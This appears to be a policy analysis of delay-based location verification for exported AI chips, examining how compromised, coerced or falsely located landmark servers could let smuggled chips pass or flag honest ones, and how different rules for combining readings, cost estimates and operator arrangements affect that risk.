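# Compromised, coerced and falsely located landmark servers in AI chip location verification

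## What is a landmark server, and what is it trusted to do?

A landmark server, or landmark, is a computer at a known position that times how long another machine takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the other machine can be. Network researchers have located internet hosts this way since the early 2000s, using the name active geolocation (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024, *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*). Policy researchers now want to use the technique on exported AI chips. Landmarks around the world would query a chip, and the delays would show whether it is still in a country where US rules allow it.

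The location estimate is only as reliable as the landmarks. Someone could hack a landmark, bribe or threaten the company that runs it, or record a false position for it, and the government of the country where it stands could take control of it. Public accounts of chip smuggling describe dummy servers and relabelled chips, not attacks on landmarks, but this offers little reassurance because landmark systems for AI chips are only now coming into use. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from older research on locating internet hosts, from theory, and from other systems that depend on distant machines.

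### Why regulators want to know where chips are

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces the controls, has considered licences case by case for chips up to Nvidia's H200, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Whatever the rules, BIS has trouble detecting violations. IFP's Tao Burga said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the agency had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

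Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. A working location check would have shown which particular chips to ask about. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put the company and six affiliates on its trade blacklist in November 2026 over suspected diversion to China.

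Sending inspectors is the obvious alternative, but people can fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that filled a site with non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China.

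Satellite positioning is an unreliable way to locate AI chips, because data-centre walls often block the signal and civilian GPS is unencrypted, so a cheap transmitter can imitate it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the fullest treatment of the alternatives. It cites a spoofing rig that cost about $200, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments registering anything wrong. Even with a clear, genuine signal, the regulator would rely on a position that the chip itself reports from a building the suspect controls.

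Internet (IP) addresses are no better evidence of location. An address can be traced to the organisation that registered it, but that organisation's mailing address can be in a different region of the world from its machines, which is why *WHEREIS* (2026) audits registrations. Traffic can also pass through a proxy, which makes it appear to come from someone else's address. IAPS cites a demonstrated attack on IP-based positioning that cost under $120.

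### One check, step by step

The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored in it, and sends the signature back. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and records the time between sending the challenge and receiving the signature, called the round-trip time (RTT).

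The signature ties the reply to one particular chip, so an unrelated computer in a permitted country cannot answer for it. Requiring a fresh reply stops the chip holder, meaning whoever has physical control of the chip, from recording a signed reply and having a computer near the landmark replay it later.

An implementation plan with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how the exchange would work in practice. Most AI accelerators cannot run the exchange alone, so the ordinary processor in the chip's server handles the connection and passes along messages that the accelerator has signed. The design has to stop that processor from copying the signing key. The first landmark to make contact gives the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location. Each then takes typically 20 timing readings and keeps the lowest.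 Queues and congestion can only add time, so the lowest reading is closest to the signal's travel time alone.

The chip needs only to prove its identity reliably, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which also calls for stronger physical protection against someone extracting its key. That concern is reasonable, since a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warns that commercial on-chip security is not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

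A rudimentary version of location verification has already run on H100 chips, Nvidia is developing its own, and a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond, so in all of these cases the check starts only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network.

### From delay to distance

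Light covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and roughly two thirds of that in glass fibre, or 200 km per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice, so each millisecond of RTT allows for at most 100 km of separation:

distance in km ≤ 100 × RTT in milliseconds

A reply after 10 ms means that the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. On a map, this distance bound is a circle centred on the landmark, with the chip somewhere inside. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap, but it passes if even one circle contains no forbidden territory.

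IAPS gives an example with real delay figures, in which a Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, it answers in about 9.3 ms, which places it within 933 km of Osaka. That circle excludes China but includes part of North Korea, which IAPS discounts because a chip there could hardly reach Osaka so fast. If the company has instead sold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes about 48.5 ms, and the radius grows to 4,848 km, which is too large to rule out China.

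Neither bound is tight. Osaka is only about 400 km from Tokyo and about 1,400 km from Shanghai. The formula assumes a straight fibre with nothing in the way, but real internet routes aren't like that. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. The same paper gives a worse example. The average RTT between Seoul and Shanghai is around 356 ms, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times further away. For an RTT of 356 ms, the formula gives a bound of 35,600 km, which is too large to exclude any place on Earth.

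Smaller delays also matter. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which applied the method to websites, cites earlier measurements in which the edge of the network, where a machine joins the wider internet, inflated delay by the equivalent of about 5 ms. Five milliseconds of RTT corresponds to 500 km. The time the chip takes to compute its signature also adds to the measured RTT.

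The usual way to shrink these circles is calibration. Because the landmarks' locations are already known, timing messages between them shows how delay relates to distance on the routes that traffic actually takes. The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* adopts a procedure that uses these measurements to produce a curve giving the greatest plausible distance for each delay. The curve is set so that about 95% of the observed pairs fall below it and the rest exceed it. The calibrated bound is therefore a statistical claim, whereas a bound from the speed of light in fibre holds for anything that travels through fibre.

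Some researchers convert delay to distance using a single fixed speed. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) cites earlier work in which effective speeds stayed below four ninths of the speed of light on all but 0.04% of measured paths. At that speed, a 10 ms round trip means a distance of at most about 670 km. The paper's own test uses the looser limit of two thirds of the speed of light, so that it calls a claimed location impossible only when it really is. A single speed also hides a lot of variation in delay. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) found that even a common pair of countries can show several distinct ranges of delay, depending on the physical route.

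How much this matters depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to confirm where rented processors were, using public measurement points as landmarks. In one run, 30 of 48 points gave usable readings, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of eleven decoy sites, including New York and Mumbai, but Reykjavik passed along with the claimed site in Sofia. In another run, 168 points were usable, and the nearest got an answer in 0.79 ms, which gave a circle with a radius of 79 km. Together, the readings placed the processor within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven decoys.

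### Near is provable, far is not

A chip holder can always delay replies by holding them back or sending them over a longer route, but cannot make them arrive sooner than the signal can travel the distance. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply could come from a distant chip, a nearby chip on a bad route, or a nearby chip whose holder is stalling.

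The check therefore has to require proof that the chip is in a permitted place. Slow replies to a landmark inside China would not show whether the chip was in China. IAPS proposes that if a reply takes longer than a set number of milliseconds, the regulator should treat a restricted location as still possible and investigate further. Under this rule, delaying replies would not help the chip holder avoid an investigation. AI Frontiers similarly notes that slowed replies would produce a suspiciously broad range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

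Added delay can mislead software that has to name a machine's most likely location, because enlarging some circles and not others shifts the middle of their overlap. IAPS reports experiments from 2010 in which Gill and colleagues used delay alone to move a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Enlarging a circle never excludes the true position, so a system that only checks whether the overlap includes forbidden territory is much harder to fool this way.

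The drawback is false alarms, in which the check flags a chip in a permitted place as possibly elsewhere. These are a particular problem near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Russian Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive replies in under 1 ms to exclude Kaliningrad, and plenty of honest equipment will be slower than that. IAPS also considers using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no technology could beat and which would allow 150 km per millisecond of RTT. It guesses from limited experiments with real delay data that honest chips might then fail the check more than half the time.

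A chip holder can make responses arrive faster by using relays and private fibre lines ("dark fibre") to avoid delay that ordinary routing adds. This threatens calibrated bounds in particular, but it is a separate problem from bad landmarks.

### Four things taken on trust

The asymmetry protects the regulator against the chip holder but not against the landmark. The landmark can record a false time even though the speed of light limits how soon a reply can arrive.

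A landmark is trusted first to be where its record places it, because that position is the centre of the circle. If the record is wrong, the circle is in the wrong place. These records often rely on unverified claims. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) reports that operators themselves declare the coordinates of the 1,771 registered "anchors" in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network that researchers use heavily. Alpay and Alpay found this problem by accident when one of the 169 Atlas probes that responded in their larger run reported an RTT of under a millisecond. Its registered location was too distant for that to be physically possible, so they excluded it. Calibration depends on the same records because it uses the distances between landmarks.

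The landmark is also trusted to time the exchange and report the result. IAPS suggests that a system could rely on the landmark's clock alone, since keeping accurate time on the chip creates its own security problems. That is sensible, but it leaves the chip with no independent record that could expose a false reading.

Landmarks also hold secret signing keys. In the implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips*, they sign their distance estimates before sharing them so that recipients can detect forgeries. Anyone who copies a key can produce readings that look genuine without further access to the server. In designs where the chip measures its own distance from landmarks, the landmarks also need keys to authenticate themselves to the chip. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For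 Chips* that a private data centre can impersonate any server that does not authenticate itself, so the chip could wrongly register that it is 5 ms from a Google machine.

The last component is the software that combines the readings. In *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning*, a central "Manager" chooses three verifiers around the claimed location, gathers their timings and decides whether to accept the claim. IAPS leaves open whether landmarks would coordinate among themselves or report to a central server. Whoever controls a central server can choose which landmarks to consult and which answers to keep, and so could produce a false result even if every landmark were honest.

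### Three classes of adversary

How well these assumptions hold depends on the attacker. IAPS uses three classes of attacker taken from CNAS. Minimally adversarial actors, such as a US technology company, spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid being caught. Covertly adversarial actors, such as a shell company buying for someone else, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial actors, such as a hostile state or its intelligence service, spend heavily and do not mind being discovered.

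IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter minimal adversaries and probably covert ones, who would struggle to keep a false location consistent every time. It claims only that the check would raise open adversaries' costs and occasionally catch them.

Brass and Aarne were thinking mainly of chip holders, but the classes fit anyone who might corrupt a landmark. A technician bribed to alter readings could lose their job, so they will avoid leaving anything odd in the logs. A government that controls the building may not care whether anyone notices, so the threat of exposure would do little to deter it.

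## Who runs the landmarks for AI chips?

As of December 2026, the nearest thing to a working landmark network for AI chips belongs to Nvidia, which also designs the chips. Policy researchers have proposed other operators, including the US government, a certified contractor and a mix of cloud companies. The choice of operator determines whose staff could alter a reading and who could notice the change. So far, the public plans contain more detail on what landmarks would cost than on how to protect them.

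### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and offers free to owners of its data-centre processors. A small program on each server, called the agent, sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. According to Nvidia's developer post, these include power use, temperature, workload, memory errors, the state of the links between processors, and driver and firmware versions. The agent cannot change anything on the machine, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

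The service also confirms identity through remote attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement about what it is or what software it runs. The agent collects measurements from the processor, signed with a certificate stored on the device. A second Nvidia service compares them with reference values from Nvidia's firmware builds and returns a pass or fail. Attestation runs daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but does not attest them.

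None of this shows where a chip is. Customers can view their machines grouped by location, but the location is a label given at enrolment, not a measurement. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the location check that Nvidia is developing will reportedly debut on Blackwell chips and measures communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Servers used this way are landmarks, whatever Nvidia calls them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communications latency, along with data from the server, to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

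On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI processors) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described the service as a tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The announcement does not extend the requirement to large established cloud companies or to firms that run their own data centres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

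Cloud companies may have commercial reasons to join anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. New BIS rules from November also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped it get approval. If clean location records do start to help companies get licences, false records will become more valuable, as will the cooperation of anyone who can produce them.

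Nvidia does not mention landmarks in its announcement or its developer post. Nor does it disclose in either one how many servers time the chips, which countries those servers are in, whether it owns or rents them, or who can physically reach them. It also does not explain there how many servers' timings must be consistent with a location before a chip passes, or what happens when the timings conflict. It is unclear whether BIS would receive the individual timings or only a result.

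Some of this may be worth keeping secret. IAPS points out that a chip holder who wants to fake a specific location by delaying some replies more than others needs to know roughly where the landmarks are. But keeping the addresses secret offers limited protection, because whoever runs the chip's network can see which machines contact it. Nvidia could also publish its security standards, or let an outside auditor test them, without revealing any addresses.

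### What Congress may require

Nvidia's requirement is company policy, which Nvidia can change. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and supporters now want to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes.

In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export-control measures to the NDAA. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 18 November, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that the chip bill was part of the negotiations and that the final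 text was due in December.

Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico's report of 3 December. The item does not name the bills, so his support is good news for the Chip Security Act's backers but does not guarantee that the act will be in the final defense bill. The act's tracking requirements may be easier to meet than the industry has publicly suggested. Newsroom America summarises a November report in MIT Technology Review that Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, one of the act's backers in the House, that the requirements were technically feasible.

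The bill does not require landmarks. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, within a year of the bill becoming law. The committee's March version defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and its examples include periodic on-site audits. Rehman counts about four options, including delay-based verification, and says any one of them is enough.

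It is less clear who would choose the mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, reads the bill as leaving the choice to Commerce. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that companies would choose and that Commerce could add secondary mechanisms if needed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, likewise emphasises that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips are in authorised places. Under that arrangement, the industry would most likely own the landmarks.

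The definition and the deadline clause, as Rehman quotes them, contain no rule about who may run a landmark, which countries it may be in or how its operator must protect it. The closest wording is "reliable", which Commerce could use to justify landmark standards when it writes the detailed regulations, though neither clause requires it to.

### How many landmarks, and at what cost

IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries. It counts a place as covered if the nearest restricted country is further away than the distance bound. A landmark 5,000 km from the nearest restricted border can therefore accept any reply that takes less than 50 ms, whereas one in Gdansk needs a reply in less than 1 ms. IAPS suggests only a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. It would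 place one in each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia.

This layout is economical, but near China and Russia, where someone would have the most to gain from a false reading, the result for a whole city's chips could depend on one server.

IAPS proposes using ordinary servers that their operators have stripped down to run only the landmark programs. The servers would have malware protection and sit in caged racks to keep people away from the hardware. These are standard precautions, and the paper lists them without testing them against its own three classes of adversary. It acknowledges that landmarks are open to cyberattack like any other server.

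IAPS estimates that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A footnote gives the underlying rates, which Brass and Aarne call extremely tentative: $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. At those rates, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with the overall estimate.

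Avellar and Grunewald estimate much higher costs: up to $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They cite Brass and Aarne for these numbers, but the annual range does not appear in that paper, and what it includes is unclear. Even at IAPS's highest running cost, $2.5 million a year would pay for about 385 landmarks and $12.5 million for more than 1,900. Either Avellar and Grunewald assume a far denser network or they expect each landmark to cost far more.

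A denser network is plausible if regulators want precision. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan, cites one study that achieved accuracy within a 100 km radius in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. At IAPS's rates, running 450 landmarks would cost $0.9 million to $2.9 million a year, which reaches the bottom of the higher estimate. Voltgrid News quotes a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A distance bound that small requires a reply in roughly a third of a millisecond, so nearly every city that hosts AI chips would need a landmark in or beside it.

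Extra landmarks could also be used to check one another. Putting four at each of 40 sites, instead of one, would raise the yearly running cost to between $320,000 and $1.04 million at IAPS's rates, which is small next to the value of the chips. But those rates cover only fees and maintenance. Someone would also have to inspect the racks, watch for intrusions and confirm that each server was still at its recorded location, and most of the cost of that work is staff.

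### Whom each arrangement asks the regulator to trust

If the manufacturer runs the landmarks, the regulator has to trust one company for almost everything. Nvidia already puts the secret keys in its chips, writes the firmware and runs the service that checks whether a chip is genuine. If it also ran the landmarks, it would measure the distance and report the result, even though its revenue comes from selling the chips. A single intruder in the right part of Nvidia's network might then be able to falsify both a chip's identity and its location.

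This arrangement is also the quickest to set up, since the company that holds the keys does not have to share access. Avellar and Grunewald choose it for their plan, in which manufacturers update the firmware and set up landmarks in or near major data-centre hubs. BIS would periodically ask exporters or chip users to start a check with the nearest landmark. As described, the check uses only one landmark, so there would be no other reading to compare with a false one.

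Avellar and Grunewald recognise that a compromised landmark could report false times. They suggest a central registry of where each chip should be and a dense set of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion. Neither does much against this attack on its own. The registry would catch a chip that appeared to be in the wrong place, but a compromised landmark would presumably make it appear to be in the right one. More landmarks help only if the system compares the times reported by several of them.

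Having a government run the landmarks removes the commercial motive. IAPS names BIS and the manufacturers as candidates to verify locations but does not choose between them. Cost would probably not rule out government operation, since even $12.5 million a year is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Capacity is the harder constraint. Avellar and Grunewald favour methods that rely on the private sector because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and a badly maintained government landmark would be no safer than a commercial one.

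Running landmarks abroad would also be awkward for a US agency, because it would need space in foreign data centres and companies there would have to let their chips respond to US government servers. IAPS asks what oversight would prevent such a system from infringing on civil liberties. Avellar and Grunewald hope that verification methods built for export controls could later support international AI agreements, but other governments would have little reason to accept readings from landmarks that only the US government controlled.

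CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, a central system that uses delay-based checks to generate leads and physical inspections to follow them up. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changed hands. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. BIS would have to trust the third party, but it would at least set the standards and could withdraw the certification.

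CSET's timetable could let Nvidia's service become the standard before a certified landmark operator exists. CSET recommends starting with a flexible period in which each responsible company uses the method it prefers, after which BIS could mandate whichever method worked best. Nvidia's service already has a large installed base, and the United States does not yet have an accreditation system even for the export auditors that Avellar and Grunewald discuss.

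GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, has an obvious interest in having outside operators run the landmarks. Its proposal with the American Security Fund, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, combines chip identity checks with landmarks, described as "Ground Truth" servers.

The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* would instead rent landmarks from several cloud companies in different regions. The stated reason for using several companies is to make it expensive to knock the network offline by flooding it with traffic, but this also limits how many landmarks one dishonest company could control. Each landmark could run its measuring program in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and keys safe from the machine's owner. Remote attestation would let others check that nobody had altered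 the program. IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald warn about bad landmarks, while this plan assumes there will be some and adopts a calculation designed to stay accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised.

If the regulator rents landmarks from several cloud companies, it has to trust that most of them are honest and that they would not collude. Finding enough suitable companies may be difficult. The plan advises against data centres that route traffic over private backbone networks, because these can add artificial delay, and the largest cloud companies rely heavily on such networks. Many cloud companies also buy AI chips themselves, so the owner of a landmark's hardware could be a chip holder under investigation. Even with several companies, a central office still has to issue the landmarks' signing keys, maintain the list of their positions and distribute their software, and a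 corrupt employee there could affect every landmark at once.

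## What can one bad landmark do to the result?

A bad landmark can report a delay that is too short or too long. If the delay is too short, the circle on the map is too small, and a chip in Shanghai can appear to be in Japan. If it is too long, the circle is too big, and the regulator can no longer rule out China for a chip that is in Tokyo. Smugglers will mostly want the short delay, because it produces a false acceptance.

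A chip holder cannot get an honest landmark to measure a delay too short for the distance, because a reply cannot arrive sooner than the signal can travel. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) is a design for checking locations on blockchain networks whose members have no reason to trust one another. It assumes that a bad landmark can report any delay, however short.

IAPS suspects that taking over a landmark would also let an attacker fake a location more reliably than interfering with the traffic would, because the attacker would not have to account for congestion or route changes.

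### A false reading from Osaka

In the IAPS example of the Japanese company, an honest landmark in Osaka cannot rule out China for a chip in Shanghai. IAPS uses one-way times, which are half the round trips given earlier, so the honest landmark measures 24.24 ms, which places the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka.

Now suppose someone controls the Osaka landmark and makes it report 4.665 ms, the time the regulator expects from a chip in Tokyo, where this one is registered. The bound falls to 933 km, which does not reach China, so the chip passes. A signal in fibre takes at least 7 ms to cover the 1,400 km from Shanghai, so the reading is impossible, but the regulator could see that only if it already knew the chip was in Shanghai.

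One defence IAPS considers is discarding any result that is too vague. This might catch some chip holders who delay their replies, but not a landmark that gives a falsely short reading, because that makes the result look more precise.

Causing a false alarm takes a much smaller change. The nearest corner of China, by the Russian and North Korean borders, is about 960 km from Osaka, so the chip that really is in Tokyo passes with less than 30 km to spare. Adding 0.2 ms to its one-way time would make it fail, and an auditor would struggle to tell this delay from ordinary congestion. If a bad landmark did this to every chip in Tokyo, BIS would have to investigate a lot of honest customers or relax its limit, which would make smuggling easier.

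Long readings can also hide a chip that investigators are trying to find. IAPS hopes location checks will help trace stolen or missing chips, and such a search depends heavily on the closest landmark. In Alpay and Alpay's larger run, the smallest circle had a radius of 79 km and came from a single landmark. If that landmark had reported a round trip of 20 ms, its circle would have had a radius of 2,000 km, and the search would have depended on the other landmarks nearby.

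### Why honest landmarks may not expose it

Honest readings from the other landmarks timing the same chip often don't expose the false one, because each gives only a maximum distance from the landmark to the chip. If the chip is in Shanghai, the circle drawn from each honest reading includes Shanghai, but a large enough circle also includes Tokyo, so it is consistent with the false reading.

An honest landmark in Taipei would be about 690 km from Shanghai and 2,100 km from Tokyo. A one-way time under 10.5 ms would prove that the chip was not in Tokyo, and a chip in Shanghai might well answer that fast. The chip holder can avoid giving this proof by delaying replies to Taipei. The holder may not need to delay replies to a landmark in Seoul, because the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai is already slow enough that the resulting circle covers the whole Earth.

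*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) examines the same problem for a network whose servers check one another's locations without trusted landmarks. If the attacker controls both the server being checked and the one timing it, they can report whatever time fits the false location, which the paper calls "perfect manipulation". If the timing server is honest, the attacker can still delay replies to it, but this works only when the false location is further from the timing server than the true one. When the false location is closer, the attacker would have to speed the reply up, which is impossible.

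The most useful honest landmarks are therefore the ones near where the chip is supposed to be. A signal from a chip in Tokyo would normally reach a landmark across the city within a millisecond or so. If the chip were in Shanghai, the signal would take at least about 9 ms to reach that landmark, whatever the chip holder did.

A slow reply is still weak evidence of cheating. In Kohls and Diaz's simulations, honest servers failed the speed test with more than half of the servers that timed them, even when nobody was attacking the network. The Tokyo landmark would have failed to confirm the chip's location without contradicting the Osaka reading. The outcome then depends on whether the regulator has decided in advance that one confirmation is enough.

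Past readings could help. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip usually takes to reply and investigating sudden changes. If a chip moved to Shanghai after a year in Tokyo, its delays to the honest landmarks would probably change, even if Osaka kept reporting 4.665 ms. IAPS acknowledges that new network connections can cause similar changes. The method also fails for a chip that went straight to Shanghai, because the honest landmarks would have no Tokyo readings for comparison.

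### Three ways to combine the readings

Whether one false reading decides the result depends on how the software combines it with the others. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Smuggled chip, one false short reading | Honest chip, one false long reading |
|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest landmark | Passes | Flagged if the bad landmark is the one used |
| Use the overlap of all circles | Passes unless an honest circle contradicts the false one | Passes if the other landmarks can rule out forbidden territory |
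| Quorum rule that tolerates one bad landmark | Flagged | Passes if at least two other landmarks can each rule out forbidden territory |

IAPS's example uses the nearest landmark. If the software picks that landmark by the shortest delay, a bad landmark can determine the result by reporting a falsely short one. It need not be in Asia. A bad landmark in Lisbon could report a one-way time of 5 ms, which would place the chip within 1,000 km of Lisbon and so outside China. Checking the result against the chip's registered location would stop this, so a smuggler would have reason to corrupt only the landmarks near that location.

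*Landmark-based data location verification in the cloud* (Irain, Jorda and Mammeri, 2017) reviews methods for checking where cloud companies keep their customers' data. More than half of these methods use every circle and conclude that the machine must be where all of them overlap. Adding a circle can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so once the false Osaka circle has excluded China, no accurate reading from another landmark can put China back.

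The extra circles do make a contradiction more likely. If an honest circle does not touch the false one, there is no overlap, and the regulator knows that something is wrong but not which landmark to blame, or whether anyone is to blame. Irain and colleagues point out that circles can also fail to meet when a reply is faster than any recorded during calibration, because the software then underestimates the distance.

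This gives an attacker another way to cause a false alarm. A bad landmark in Beijing could report a one-way time of 1 ms for an honest chip in Tokyo. Its circle would then extend only 200 km from Beijing and would not overlap the circle from an accurate Osaka reading, which would place the chip in or near Japan.

A false recorded position can do similar damage. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, one of three landmarks gives a false position, which makes a machine in the United States appear to be in Mexico.

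Their own system uses a quorum rule. It treats a place as possible if at least (1 − β)n circles cover it, where n is the number of landmarks and β is the share that might be bad. With ten landmarks and β set at 0.3, a place counts as possible if at least seven circles cover it. To tolerate one bad landmark, the regulator would rule out a place only if it fell outside at least two circles.

Suppose the regulator has landmarks in Osaka, Seoul and Taipei, and only the Osaka one is bad. The false Osaka circle excludes Shanghai, but the other two include it. Shanghai therefore remains a possible location, and the regulator flags the chip.

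An honest chip in Tokyo would fail as well. Seoul and Taipei are both closer to China than to Tokyo, so any circle around either city that reaches Tokyo also includes part of China. Osaka is the only one of the three landmarks that can show a Tokyo chip is outside China, and the rule requires two.

A second landmark in Japan would prevent one bad landmark from passing a smuggled chip, but then either one could block honest chips by reporting long delays. With three landmarks in Japan, each close enough to Tokyo to show that a chip there is not in China, one bad landmark could neither pass a smuggled chip nor block an honest one. This would require a denser network than IAPS proposes for East Asia.

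Even a dense network gives some wrong results under this kind of rule. Sheng and colleagues tested their network with up to 450 landmarks and report a 12% error rate when 2% of the landmarks are bad.

### How much difference a few bad landmarks make

Few researchers have measured the effect of bad landmarks, because most work on checking locations assumes that the landmarks are honest. Irain and colleagues list six kinds of attack, and the cloud company is the attacker in all six.

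*ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) also addresses dishonest cloud companies. It lets customers check that a company has stored backup copies of their files in the agreed place. The server must prove that it holds the files while verifiers at known positions time its replies, and Intel SGX, a type of secure enclave, provides a trusted measurement of the computing time. According to IAPS, this work shows that an adversary who manipulates a third of the landmarks can shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

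A 700 km shift would easily move a chip's estimated location from Kaliningrad to Gdansk, but it is only half the distance from Shanghai to Osaka. The figure is also hard to apply to a pass-or-fail check, because it measures how far the estimate moves, whereas a smuggler needs only one circle that excludes the forbidden country. A third of the landmarks is a lot to take over, since the adversary would need 13 in a network of 40. IAPS says the effect depends heavily on the size of the network, the number of landmarks taken over and how false their readings are.

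The location of the bad landmarks also matters. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems*, by Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues, simulates a network in which participants time one another and some of them cheat. One of its two datasets covers 152 hosts and comes from WonderNetwork, which also supplied the ping times for IAPS's Japan example. In one set of tests, a single participant claimed a false location and four helpers reported timings in its favour. Helpers near the false location made the cheat harder to detect because they could report short times consistent with the claim, while helpers near the true location made little difference.

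A corrupt landmark in Osaka is therefore far more useful than one in Shanghai to a smuggler whose chips are supposedly in Tokyo. A regulator with a limited security budget should probably spend it on the landmarks near the largest registered customers, particularly where only one or two landmarks can confirm a chip's location.

Roeschlin and colleagues' system flags a participant once a set number of its timings fail to match the location it claims. Raising that number protects honest participants from false accusations but lets more cheats through. Their simulated attackers did not try to frame anyone, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate false alarms.

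Kohls and Diaz consider whether a bad server could frame an honest one. In their main simulations, at least 80 other servers measure timings to each server, and its score is the share of those pairings with plausible timings. One bad server can therefore lower an honest server's score by at most 1.25 percentage points. Doing so also lowers its own score, because each failed measurement counts against both servers. AI chip landmarks would not face that penalty unless someone designed a score for them.

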